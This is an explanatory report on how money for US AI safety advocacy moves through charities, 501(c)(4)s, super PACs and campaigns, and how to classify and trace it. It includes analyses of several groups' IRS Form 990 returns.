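# AI safety advocacy and political spending outside public grant databases

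## How political money for AI safety moves, and who must report it

AI safety advocacy is the effort to persuade lawmakers, officials and voters to reduce the risk of catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence. In the United States, charities have done much of this work by publishing research and briefing officials, and philanthropic funders list many of their grants to those charities online. Since 2024, more of the money has gone to organisations that lobby and campaign openly, and no single public record covers that money.

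The disclosure rules for a donation depend on who receives it. Someone worried about AI can give to a charity (a 501(c)(3) in the tax code), a "social welfare" nonprofit that may lobby without limit (a 501(c)(4)), a candidate's campaign, or a super PAC, which is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to federal candidates. A super PAC must publish the donor's name, usually within months, but a 501(c)(4) may never have to. Nonprofits send tax returns to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), campaigns and super PACs report to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), and lobbyists report to Congress.

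### The fights that drew the money

A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest AI models to take steps to reduce the risk of catastrophe. The Center for AI Safety, a research charity, co-sponsored the bill with the youth group Encode Justice and the progressive nonprofit Economic Security Project Action. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. The bill passed the State Assembly 49–15 and the State Senate 29–9, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Some supporters said the bill failed because its opponents had spent years building ties to the governor, while the safety side had none.

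In 2025 the argument moved to Washington and to preemption, the use of federal law to override state law. The House passed a budget bill with a 10-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Senators cut the moratorium to five years and applied it only to states that wanted a share of $500 million in new federal funding. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from the bill, The Markup reported. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America credited pressure from a wide range of groups. Opponents included the Teamsters, the NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals, so money spent against the moratorium was not necessarily spent on AI safety advocacy.

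States continued to legislate in 2025, when California enacted SB 53 and New York enacted the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Both are aimed at developers of frontier models, the most capable AI systems. The New York law requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information on their safeguards, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*. One of the law's sponsors, state assemblyman Alex Bores, entered a race for Congress in October 2025.

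By November, Republicans in Congress were again circulating preemption language, as Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). In December, President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws, which The Markup covered in *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). Six months later, states were regulating more, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (2026).

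In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft bill that would bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted that Trahan's office listed the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois among those the bill would "federalize". Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the lobbying group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake". His group had already begun running ads in Massachusetts to press Trahan.

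By then, far larger sums were going into the midterm campaign. Leading the Future, a super PAC funded mainly by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, favours national AI rules over state ones. Its network set out to defeat Bores. Super PACs linked to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) backed by the AI company Anthropic, spent on the other side. Michigan Public reported that groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic together spent more than $15 million on messages for and against Bores before the June primary in Manhattan.

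Congress did little. In September, *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) described a modest measure on AI's electricity costs as the only step Congress could plausibly take before the election. In October, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found AI super PACs changing tactics amid a bipartisan backlash. Most of the Republicans they backed lost in November, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

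The election left AI policy unsettled. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy* (2026), Juan Londono of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, expects the new Congress to want strict AI rules, which the president could veto, and hopes for a light-touch compromise. Preemption of state AI laws was still in dispute at the end of November, when Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) profiled EPIC, which had fought every federal attempt at it since December 2025. Both sides therefore have reason to keep spending after 2026.

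### What each vehicle may do

Charities offer donors a tax deduction and in exchange accept the tightest limits on political activity. The IRS's comparison of tax-exempt groups lists legislative advocacy by a 501(c)(3) as limited and advocacy for candidates as prohibited. Under the IRS's *Restriction of political campaign intervention by Section 501(c)(3) tax-exempt organizations*, even a public statement for or against a candidate on the charity's behalf breaks the ban, and the charity can lose its tax exemption.

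*Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025), a Congressional Research Service guide, describes two tests for how much a charity may lobby. Under the test that applies to most charities, lobbying may form "no substantial part" of what they do, and the IRS decides case by case what is substantial. A public charity, meaning one with broad support, can choose a numerical test instead. It may then spend on lobbying 20% of its first $500,000 of yearly expenditure, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a total of $1 million. By that formula, a charity reaches the ceiling when it spends $17 million a year. Appeals to the public to contact legislators have their own limit, a quarter as large. A charity that exceeds either the overall limit or the limit on public appeals owes a 25% tax on the excess. Chung cites a 2012 estimate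 that fewer than 2% of eligible charities had chosen the numerical test.

A 501(c)(4) may devote itself entirely to lobbying if the lobbying serves its social welfare purpose. It may also campaign for candidates, as long as campaigning is not its primary activity. No fixed percentage defines "primary". The IRS considers staff time and the purpose of each activity as well as money, the courts have not settled the wording of the test, and Congress has used spending bills to stop the IRS from writing clearer rules. Outsiders therefore cannot assume that a 501(c)(4) spends any particular share of its budget on elections.

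Gifts to these groups generally earn no charitable deduction, under the IRS's *Donations to Section 501(c)(4) organizations*, but they do offer donors privacy. On Form 990, a nonprofit's yearly public tax return, a 501(c)(4) must report the amount of each large gift, generally $5,000 or more, but not the giver's name. Public charities do give the IRS the names, which it removes from the public copy. Only private foundations, which are charities funded by one or a few sources, must let the public see who gave. Donor privacy may be one reason 501(c)(4)s have taken on much more campaign work in recent decades, according to the Joint Committee on Taxation's *Present Law and Background Relating to the Federal Tax Treatment of Political Campaign and Lobbying Activities*.

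Super PACs may take unlimited sums from people, companies and unions, as the FEC's *Registering as a Super PAC* explains, and must register within 10 days of raising or spending more than $1,000 in a calendar year. They mainly make independent expenditures, which urge a vote for or against a candidate without coordination with any campaign. By contrast, the FEC's *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025) lists a limit of $3,500 per election on a person's gift to a candidate's campaign. The primary and the general election count separately, so a donor can give one candidate $7,000 over the cycle, according to Inside Political Law's *FEC Raises Contribution Limits for 2025-2026* (2025). For 2024 the limit was $3,300 per election.

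| Vehicle | What it may do | Deductible? | Donor's name public? | Where it files | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(3) charity | Research, education, limited lobbying; no campaigning | Yes | No for public charities; yes for private foundations | IRS; Congress if it has registered lobbyists | Tax return: 4½ months after the fiscal year ends, or 10½ with an extension. Lobbying: quarterly |
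| 501(c)(4) | Unlimited lobbying; campaigning, if not its primary activity | Generally no | Usually no | IRS; Congress for lobbying; FEC for its own election ads | Same as a charity for tax and lobbying; 24 or 48 hours for larger election ads |
| Super PAC | Unlimited independent expenditures; no gifts to federal candidates | No | Yes, above a $200 threshold | FEC | Monthly or quarterly (twice a year for quarterly filers in odd years); 24 or 48 hours for larger election ads |
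| Federal candidate's campaign | Campaigning | No | Yes, above a $200 threshold | FEC | Quarterly, with extra reports near elections; 48 hours for late gifts of $1,000 or more |

The 24- and 48-hour reports on election ads are the closest thing a researcher has to live data. Under the FEC's *48-hour reports* guidance, once a committee's independent expenditures in a race reach $10,000, it must report them within 48 hours of the ad's appearance. The FEC's rule lowers the threshold to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours in the last 20 days before the vote. The committee reports the same spending again in its next regular filing, so adding the two sets of reports together counts it twice.

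Even super PAC disclosures can leave out the original donor. A company can be the donor on record, and Super Lawyers' *How To Form a Super PAC* points out that a gift through a limited liability company often conceals the person behind it. The Campaign Legal Center's *From Dysfunctional to Destructive* (2025), a watchdog's review of FEC cases, describes outcomes that let wealthy donors keep using such "straw" donors and let super PACs buy some election ads without reporting them promptly. At least one AI company has given through a stand-in donor, though not a hidden one. Perplexity, which may not spend on elections because it is a government contractor, gave $100,000 to Leading the Future through an entity called Perplex AI, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*.

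### One gift of $1 million

Suppose a donor has $1 million to give in March 2026, and every nonprofit in question keeps its books by the calendar year.

If the money goes to a public charity, a researcher looking in December 2026 will find nothing unless the donor or the charity has announced the gift. The charity's return for 2026 is due in May 2027, or in November with the usual extension. It will show a $1 million gift without the donor's name. Schedule C, the part of the return for political activity, will show what the charity spent on lobbying. If the charity had chosen the numerical test and the gift were its whole budget, it could spend up to $175,000 on lobbying without tax, including at most $43,750 on appeals to the public. A donor with an income of $5 million saves about $341,000 in federal income tax if the whole gift qualifies under the 2026 rules, a saving the other routes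 don't offer. The gift then costs the donor about $659,000.

If the donor instead gives the $1 million to a 501(c)(4), the group might spend $300,000 on lobbyists and $300,000 on ads about a bill, then pass $400,000 to a super PAC. The researcher will find the lobbying in quarterly reports to Congress during 2026, under the group's name but not the donor's. The ads are harder to find because ads that ask a member of Congress to oppose a measure, without asking anyone to vote, generally need no FEC report. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran ads of this kind in Massachusetts. *Title 52 Voting and Elections*, PolicyRisk's summary of the statute, notes that broadcast ads naming a candidate shortly before an election can require a report if spending exceeds $10,000. Otherwise the $300,000 will appear only in 2027, within the group's total expenses.

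The $400,000 is easier to trace, though not to its original donor. The super PAC must list the gift in its next regular report, with the 501(c)(4) as the donor. The 501(c)(4) must name the super PAC and the amount on its own tax return, a year or more later. Public First Action has used this route. Transformer counted at least $5.5 million that the group had passed to super PACs from donors it would not name.

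If the 501(c)(4) instead bought election ads itself, it would have to file a separate form with the FEC, with the same 48-hour deadline once the spending reached $10,000 (FEC, *48-hour reports for independent expenditure filers*). After a court ruling in *CREW v. FEC*, a watchdog group's lawsuit, the commission issued its *Independent expenditure reporting guidance for persons other than political committees*. A group must now identify donors who gave to influence federal elections, but it can still leave out those who gave for general support.

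A direct gift to the super PAC is easy to trace. If the committee files quarterly, the donor's name, the date and the full $1 million appear in mid-April 2026. The committee also reports each large ad buy within a day or two of the ad going on air. Federal law bars federal contractors and foreign nationals without permanent residency from giving to super PACs, but they can still give to a 501(c)(4) that lobbies.

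Giving to candidates is the slowest way to spend $1 million. At $7,000 each, the donor could back 142 of them and have $6,000 left. This would be legal, because federal law has set no overall ceiling on such gifts since a Supreme Court decision in 2014. Every gift would appear in FEC data under the donor's name, but nothing in the data would connect it to AI. A researcher could distinguish a gift from someone who fears an AI catastrophe from one by someone who cares about farm subsidies only by knowing who the donors are.

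FEC records list a candidate's donors, but readers have to guess why they gave. The motive for giving to a 501(c)(4) is fairly clear from the group's stated mission, but its filings don't name the donors.

### Why grant databases and charity returns miss most of this

A grant database is a philanthropic funder's public list of its own grants, so it does not include a software engineer's personal donation to a super PAC or a company's support for a 501(c)(4).

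Tax law also pushes institutional funders away from political recipients. Charities may not pay for campaigning, so they can't fund super PACs or candidates. Chung explains that private foundations owe a 20% tax on any lobbying expenditure and a further 100% if they fail to correct it in time, and that their managers can owe a penalty too. Private foundations also can't use the numerical test for lobbying that public charities can choose. A charity that funds a group that lobbies may itself count as lobbying. Lawyers can structure some grants around these rules, but many foundations and most donor-advised funds (charitable accounts from which a donor recommends grants) stick to 501(c)(3)s. A large funder may also want to avoid being publicly associated with a fight against a particular company or party.

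Some of this money does appear in grant databases. Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work, lists a $3 million grant from August 2024 to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a 501(c)(4). Grant databases are therefore worth checking, but they will show only what institutional funders were willing and able to give.

Charity tax returns record the lobbying that charities carry out themselves, but a charity that wants to do more lobbying often sets up a sister organisation that files its own return. For example, the Center for AI Safety is a 501(c)(3) and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund is a 501(c)(4), so a researcher who checks only the charity's return will miss the Action Fund's spending. Super PACs and federal campaigns report to the FEC and do not file Form 990.

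Disclosure is also delayed. In December 2026, the newest returns from groups that use the calendar year cover 2025. Their returns for 2026, the year of the midterms, are not due until May 2027 at the earliest.

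## Deciding which groups and dollars count as AI safety spending

*Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, October 2026) listed Public First among the AI safety PACs. Two weeks later, Sledge counted it with Leading the Future in a total of $50.7 million for the AI industry's networks in the primaries. Both relied on FEC records but classified Public First differently.

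People disagree about what counts as AI safety spending, so anyone estimating it has to decide which groups, funders, activities and years to include before opening a filing. Whether they count Anthropic's money can alone change the total by as much as $40 million.

### Three scopes

Three scopes, each wider than the last, cover the main positions people take.

- Narrow: groups whose stated purpose is to reduce catastrophic risk from AI, leaving out AI company money.
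- Middle: the narrow scope, plus money that AI companies and their staff give to the same cause.
- Broad: the middle scope, plus every other group that works for stricter AI rules, whatever harm it has in mind.

"Stricter" needs a test, since nearly everyone involved says they want some regulation. Leading the Future supported New York's RAISE Act after Governor Kathy Hochul won weaker reporting requirements and changes to the penalties, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026). It still spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, who had pushed for a tougher version. Brad Carson, who heads Public First Action, told CNBC that preemption would be natural if Washington came up with a comprehensive approach.

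A better test is whether a group wants to add to existing rules, including state laws. Leading the Future fails this test because the federal framework it favours would override stronger state rules, according to Citation Needed's *Networks*. The test has to apply to the group rather than the candidates it backs. Hashim and Irwin noted that Leading the Future spent $200,000 on Representative Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. Sorting money by candidate would count that $200,000 as safety spending.

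### Who draws the labels

Transformer, a publication about the politics of advanced AI, built and maintains the *AI Policy FEC Tracker*, which pulls in new FEC filings every six hours. The tracker's description names no funder. Transformer's staff choose committees for their "known ties to the AI industry" and group those that share funding. This criterion suits Public First better than it suits a committee funded by teachers' unions, so the choice of committees depends heavily on the staff's judgement.

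Kate Gage, executive director of the Higher Ground Institute, took spending figures from this tracker but objected to its two labels, "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety". Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, divides the field into six:

- The Tech Right, including Leading the Future, expects abundance from AI and wants one federal law.
- AI Safety, including Public First, fears catastrophe and wants binding rules for the leading developers.
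- AI Populists, including Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, object to who controls the technology.
- MAGA Populists appeared in the midterms mostly as voters who had turned against data centres.
- Pragmatists shape the text of bills.
- AI Ethics has influence but no political spending.

Gage put super PAC spending as of 6 November at $27.9 million for the Tech Right and $44.4 million for AI Safety and the AI Populists combined. Gage and Transformer agree on the amounts but categorize them differently, so an estimator can use the tracker's figures with Gage's categories.

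Molly White, who runs the reader-funded newsletter Citation Needed and its tracker of political money, is more sceptical of the safety side. Citation Needed's *Public First* introduces the network as one that "claims to be pushing for" stronger regulation. White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) combines AI and crypto super PACs in a single total of $250 million.

Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reported that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the 2026 cycle. The figure came from an analysis shared with Axios, and the article does not identify who compiled the analysis or list everything it covers.

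### Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together

Guardrails Alliance is the hardest group to place. The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech's $100M war chest* (2026) reported that two Democratic operatives, Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix, launched it on 18 June 2026 with money from tech employees, unions and parents. Gage lists teachers' and professors' unions among its backers. Thomas called it a "political home" for people who fear that the anti-regulation side of the industry is trying to buy elections, and Gage gives its aim as making AI industry money toxic, but neither description concerns catastrophic risk.

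Yet Curi calls it an AI safety group, and one of its senior advisers has argued that the two causes are the same. The adviser's post, *I was Zohran's campaign manager* (themayadecline, 2026), appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. It argues that any rule strong enough to reduce existential risk, such as a pause on frontier development, would also cut the companies' profits, so the safety campaign is fundamentally a fight against corporate power. The post adds that job losses and chatbots in schools make society less resilient to a catastrophe.

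That is a good argument for the two camps to work together. It doesn't show that Guardrails Alliance exists to prevent a catastrophe, so the group belongs in the broad scope.

Tomorrow Together is easier to classify, and it also goes in the broad scope. Its founders are Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy. Raw Story's *Democrats target four Republicans over 'nitroglycerin' issue that 'voters hate'* (2026) dates its launch to September 2026. Gold's *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* (2026) labels it by party and by its support for regulation. After the election, it began a $1.1 million research project on how to talk to voters about AI, according to ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026). A senior official said the group wanted to be ready for worse AI incidents, but the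 project's main purpose is to win votes.

This placement keeps gifts to Guardrails Alliance out of the narrow and middle totals, even though some of the AI industry employees who donated to it probably did so because they fear a catastrophe.

### Whether Anthropic's money counts

Anthropic gave Public First Action $40 million in two gifts in 2026, on terms that bar using the money in elections. According to Citation Needed, critics suspect the company of promoting policies that would benefit its business. themayadecline calls a bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026 "milquetoast" and treats it as proof that the company puts business before concern for humanity. themayadecline also argues that a stock market listing makes profit the company's primary incentive, as it would for any large corporation.

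Anthropic (2026) answered this kind of charge when it announced the first gift in February. It said that effective rules would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself, and that transparency rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models, which would spare smaller rivals. When it announced the second gift in July, Anthropic (2026) called transparency insufficient. It wanted governments to be able to verify companies' safety claims, impose civil penalties, and slow or block models that pose a serious risk of catastrophic harm. Carson explained to CNBC that the models have many benefits and many dangers, and that companies can't release them "with no government concern".

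The critics' account fits some of these policies better than others. Anthropic also wants tighter export controls on AI chips and a crackdown on distillation attacks, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a rival's. Both would hold back competitors, whatever their effect on safety. The account fits a government power to block releases less well, because Anthropic sells some of the most capable models and would be among the first companies affected.

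Estimating spending doesn't require knowing the donor's motive. If Anthropic's money pays for an ad asking Congress to require safety tests, the ad reaches the same people whether the company wants those tests for the public's sake or its own. Motive matters more for predicting whether the money will continue. The middle scope includes the gifts and the narrow scope excludes them, so readers on either side of the dispute have a total they can use.

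The rest of the Public First network also goes in the middle scope. Its priorities, which include regulation aimed at AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks, would qualify it for the narrow one, but outsiders can't separate its AI company money from the rest. Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), and Anthropic had announced giving only $20 million by then. Carson told CNBC that the undisclosed donors include employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X. Excluding the network from the narrow total probably leaves out some gifts from people with no tie to an AI company.

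### Gifts from AI company staff

FEC records list each donor's employer, and Transformer uses that field to match donors to AI companies. But an employer's name is weak evidence of a donor's motive. Greg Brockman of OpenAI funded Leading the Future, while other OpenAI employees gave money to oppose it. Citation Needed's list of donors to the Public First super PACs includes about $3.2 million from Anthropic staff by late June 2026, including $1 million from the chief executive, Dario Amodei. It also lists $500,000 under "University of California", presumably another donor's employer.

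The recipient is a better guide than the donor to whether a gift counts as AI safety spending. A gift from an AI company employee counts in the middle scope if it goes to a group whose purpose is to reduce catastrophic risk, in the broad scope if it goes to Guardrails Alliance, and in no scope if it goes to Leading the Future.

Gifts to candidates are harder to classify. Curi's $48 million includes donations from Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI and Aryan Bhatt of Redwood, an AI safety research group. It seems reasonable to count such gifts in the middle scope when a safety group also backed the candidate, and to leave out the rest unless the donor has said AI was the reason.

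Matching donors by employer would miss Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund. He told Axios that Leading the Future's early fundraising had prompted his donations, which went to candidates in both parties who seemed open to taking AI risks seriously. Curi found that donors like him mainly feared that industry money would silence candidates. That fear is more about political power than catastrophe, so these gifts fit the broad scope.

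### Groups with several causes

Americans for Responsible Innovation works on more than catastrophic risk. It joined the AFL-CIO and other unions in signing a statement on AI and workers, published by the Economic Policy Institute. The signatories warned that a narrow federal framework would leave workers exposed to new risks. But the group also fights preemption of state laws on frontier models, and Coefficient Giving has funded it. No public record splits its spending by type of harm, so this report counts all of it in the narrow scope. Readers who interpret "stated purpose" more strictly can subtract that spending, because the group files its own tax returns and lobbying reports.

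Encode gets the same treatment for the same reason.

Unions, consumer groups, climate campaigns and similar organisations have other causes, so the broad scope counts only spending that the group itself identifies as being about AI. Adding their whole budgets would make the broad total meaningless. QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future*, a campaign page against Leading the Future, claims a coalition of more than 50 grassroots organisations, including Sunrise, Indivisible and Third Act. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) applies the label "AI safety groups" broadly, and its example of analysis from such groups comes from the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns on big technology companies generally.

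### PauseAI US and other charities

PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause on frontier AI development until it is safe to proceed, is a 501(c)(3) charity, though donors' lists of 501(c)(4)s sometimes include it. It closed its fundraiser on Manifund, a platform that had been handling its tax-deductible gifts, once it had its own 501(c)(3) status. The mistake is understandable because *Please vote for PauseAI US in the donation election* described plans for a separate 501(c)(4) called the PauseAI US Action Fund. The charity also names lobbying as one of the two main parts of its work.

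PauseAI US has a narrow purpose, but most of its budget doesn't belong in an estimate of what grant databases miss. Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026), for instance, is a public record of a $200,000 grant to the group. Only the lobbying that the group reports should count.

The same goes for other charities that do advocacy. A commenter on the post *Stop donating to AI safety research* named the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Palisade as examples, and argued that the line between research and advocacy matters more than the line between 501(c)(3)s and 501(c)(4)s. The post's author agreed. They may well be right for someone deciding where to give, but tax status matters more for finding money that grant databases miss.

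### Which activities and which years

Spending counts if it goes to lobbying, ads about legislation, public education on AI policy, organising or election work, or to the salaries and rent that support them. Technical research doesn't count. Neither does lobbying by AI companies, even Anthropic, because they also lobby about taxes and government contracts and report a single quarterly total for all their lobbying.

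Counting spending by calendar year works better than by election cycle, since a figure "for the 2026 cycle" combines 2025 and 2026. Money counts in the year a group spends it, not the year it raises it, and the two amounts can differ widely. When Public First Action announced that it had raised $80 million, CNBC put its election spending at $20 million. The rest was either still in the bank or had gone to work that campaign filings don't cover.

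### Where each organisation falls

In *The Flood*, Leicht describes AI safety advocacy in Washington as "only a handful" of organisations, so the narrow list is short. It includes the Center for AI Policy, which has closed. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, said its mission was to convince Congress to pass strong AI safety legislation. Gage names two allies of the Public First network that should also be counted: Dream NYC, which has received money from staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street, and You Can Push Back, which has received money from Chris Larsen, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple.

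| Organisation | Started | Aim | Scope, and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | By 2024 | Laws to reduce catastrophic AI risk | Narrow: stated purpose |
| Center for AI Policy | By 2024; closed in 2025 | Strong AI safety legislation in Congress | Narrow: stated purpose |
| AI Policy Network; Secure AI Project | By 2025 | AI safety policy | Narrow: stated purpose |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | By August 2024 | AI safeguards, including for workers | Narrow: mixed aims, but catastrophic risk is central |
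| Encode | By 2024 | AI safeguards, with a youth focus | Narrow: mixed aims, but co-sponsored SB 1047 |
| PauseAI US | January 2024 | A pause on frontier AI development | Narrow, reported lobbying only: a charity |
| Public First network | 2025 | AI safeguards, through both parties | Middle: AI company and staff money |
| Dream NYC | By 2026 | Ally of Public First | Middle: AI company staff money |
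| You Can Push Back | By 2026 | Ally of Public First | Broad: an alliance is not a stated purpose |
| Guardrails Alliance | June 2026 | Making AI industry money toxic in politics | Broad: concerned with who controls AI |
| Tomorrow Together | September 2026 | Limits on AI and data centres; Democratic wins | Broad: partisan, with mixed aims |
| Leading the Future | August 2025 | One federal framework overriding state laws | None: seeks looser rules |

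Every group in the table that is confirmed to have started in 2024 or earlier is in the narrow scope, so the three scopes should give similar totals for 2024. The choice of scope matters far more in 2026, when Anthropic made its gifts and the populist super PACs launched.

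## Reading the tax returns of advocacy nonprofits

For most 501(c)(4)s, Form 990 is the only public record of a whole year's spending. Lobbying reports and campaign filings each cover one kind of activity, while the tax return also covers salaries, rent, lawyers and consultants. It gives little detail on what the staff, lawyers and consultants did, and it comes out late.

### Which parts of the form to read

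Small groups might not file the full Form 990. *Open Philanthropy Action Fund*, a page in ProPublica's free database of nonprofit returns, lists the thresholds. A nonprofit with less than $200,000 in revenue and less than $500,000 in assets can file a shorter version, Form 990-EZ. One with less than $50,000 in revenue only has to send the IRS an electronic postcard, which isn't included in ProPublica's database. A new group can therefore comply with the filing rules and still have no return for the public to read.

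Part IX of the full form, which breaks down expenses, is the place to start. Line 25 gives the total. Line 11 covers fees paid to outsiders, with separate entries for legal work (11b), lobbying (11d) and services not listed elsewhere (11g). If 11g exceeds a tenth of total expenses, the group is supposed to itemise it in Schedule O, which holds supplementary notes.

The lobbying entry covers only outside lobbyists, so the pay of a staff member who lobbies Congress every day appears under salaries. A 501(c)(4) generally doesn't have to report its total lobbying anywhere else on the form. The checklist in *2024 IRS Form 990 (Filed)* requires a nonprofit to file Schedule C if it supported or opposed candidates, if it is a charity that lobbied, or if it is a 501(c)(4) or similar group that collects membership dues. A 501(c)(4) that lobbies full time but collects no dues and stays out of elections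 files no Schedule C, so it discloses less about its lobbying than a charity with a small lobbying programme.

Other schedules help trace money between organisations. Schedule I names the US organisations that received grants, with amounts and purposes. Schedule F covers activity abroad, and its public version gives regions rather than names. Schedule B lists large donors, with their names withheld. The IRS's machine-readable files also leave out the amounts and show "RESTRICTED" in every field. A group must give a copy to anyone who asks, and that copy should still include the amounts, so it can be worth requesting.

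### The Center for AI Safety Action Fund in 2024

Siviq, a website that republishes IRS data on nonprofits, has the Action Fund's return for 2024. The fund took in $3,577,153, nearly all of it in contributions, and spent $2,394,762.

| Expense | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Other fees for services | $765,098 | 32% |
| Lobbying fees | $501,237 | 21% |
| Legal fees | $476,914 | 20% |
| Executive director's pay and benefits | $293,975 | 12% |
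| Other salaries | $234,023 | 10% |
| Payroll taxes, pensions and other benefits | $42,204 | 2% |
| Rent, accounting, insurance, software and the rest | $81,311 | 3% |
| Total | $2,394,762 | 100% |

The fund's spending, $2,394,762, is the figure to use in an estimate. Revenue would overstate the year's activity by about half, because the fund kept $1,182,391 of what it raised. It ended December with almost $1.9 million in cash.

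Lobbying fees alone would understate the activity by much more. They exclude the executive director and the senior policy counsel, who are two of the fund's four employees, and most of the outside help. The legal fees are nearly as large as the lobbying fees, and the fund assigned $454,641 of them to programmes rather than management. That suggests the lawyers mostly worked on policy, perhaps drafting or analysing bills, though the return does not confirm this.

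The largest entry, "other fees", is also the least informative. It makes up 32% of expenses, well above the level at which the IRS asks for an itemised list, but Schedule O doesn't include one. The fund also reported that no contractor received more than $100,000. If that is right, it must have divided its lobbying fees among at least half a dozen firms or left some of the bills unpaid at the end of the year. It may also have filled in the line incorrectly. Lobbying reports name the firms, so readers can use them to check.

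The fund's expenses grew 17-fold in a year, from $139,139 in 2023. Most of that growth reflects the fund's first full year of operation, since it formed in 2023 and hired its executive director that September. Its co-sponsorship of California's SB 1047 probably accounts for a good part of the 2024 spending, but the return doesn't divide expenses by bill, or between Sacramento and Washington.

Expenses in the fund's audited accounts are $98,798 higher than on its Form 990, because the accounts include donated services and facilities, which the form excludes. An estimate of money spent should exclude them too. The fund's description of its work mentions AI safety research, which would fall outside the count if it were technical. The return doesn't separate spending by programme, but a budget made up of lobbyists, lawyers and policy staff leaves little money for technical research, so it seems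 reasonable to count the whole amount.

The fund reported no campaign activity and made no grants. None of its $2.4 million should therefore reappear in a super PAC's receipts.

### Americans for Responsible Innovation and its sister charity

The first return from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) covers September to December 2023. Siviq lists revenue of $501,673 and expenses of $23,064 for that period, and revenue of $5,244,469 and expenses of $2,592,128 for 2024.

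The revenue figure overstates how much money ARI had available. ARI uses accrual accounting, under which a nonprofit records a firm promise of money when the donor makes it, even if payment comes later. At the end of 2024, $3.1 million of the year's revenue was still unpaid pledges. Without the pledges, ARI brought in about $2.1 million and spent about $450,000 more than that. It covered the gap with savings from 2023, and its unrestricted reserves fell to $30,427.

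ARI's return gives more detail than the Action Fund's about who did the work. It lists lobbying payments of $240,000 to Navigators Global and $227,500 to Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid, which add up to the $467,500 on the lobbying line. A third firm, DLA Piper, received $118,000 as an "advocacy & policy consultant", so that payment must be under other fees. Two firms doing related work can therefore appear on different lines because of how the client describes them.

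The return also divides expenses by programme. ARI spent $1,361,479 on advocacy and lobbying, $542,431 on policy research, $179,970 on communications and coalitions, and the rest on management and fundraising. The advocacy programme cost nearly three times as much as the outside lobbyists. By contrast, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) reported $230,000 of lobbying expenses in one quarterly filing to Congress.

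The sister charity, the Center for Responsible Innovation, is a 501(c)(3) that shares ARI's president, executive director and chief of staff. A reader could easily miss the connection, because both groups answered "no" to the form's question about related organisations. But it appears on their balance sheets, where ARI's liabilities include $110,283 "due to Center for Responsible Innovation" and the charity's assets include an entry for the same amount.

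The charity's first return, also on Siviq, lists revenue of $4,631,047 and expenses of $954,332, including a $935,000 grant to the Aspen Institute, a large policy nonprofit. The return lists the grant as "general support", but according to a note, the charity reviewed the proposal and attended the events it paid for. The charity described its programme as nonpartisan education for policymakers. It had no employees and reported no lobbying.

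Only a charity's reported lobbying counts towards the total, so the Center for Responsible Innovation adds nothing for 2024. The two groups' combined revenue was $9.9 million, but their countable spending was $2.6 million.

The charity's return gives some information about its donors in Schedule A, where a charity shows that its support is broad enough to avoid being a private foundation. The schedule totals the portion of each large donor's gifts that exceeds 2% of the charity's total support. For this charity, the threshold was about $92,600 and the excess was $3,422,137, so at least 74% of its support came from a few large donors. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, listed a $3 million grant to the charity over two years, which would account for most of that amount.

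### Groups with a tiny return or none

Siviq's *Secure AI Project* shows a 501(c)(4) that filed a return for 2024 but had barely begun to spend. Siviq places it among groups with less than $500,000 in revenue and gives it a net margin of 100%, meaning it kept practically all its revenue. Allowing for rounding, it spent at most about $2,500. Its 2025 return will be the first useful one for studying its spending.

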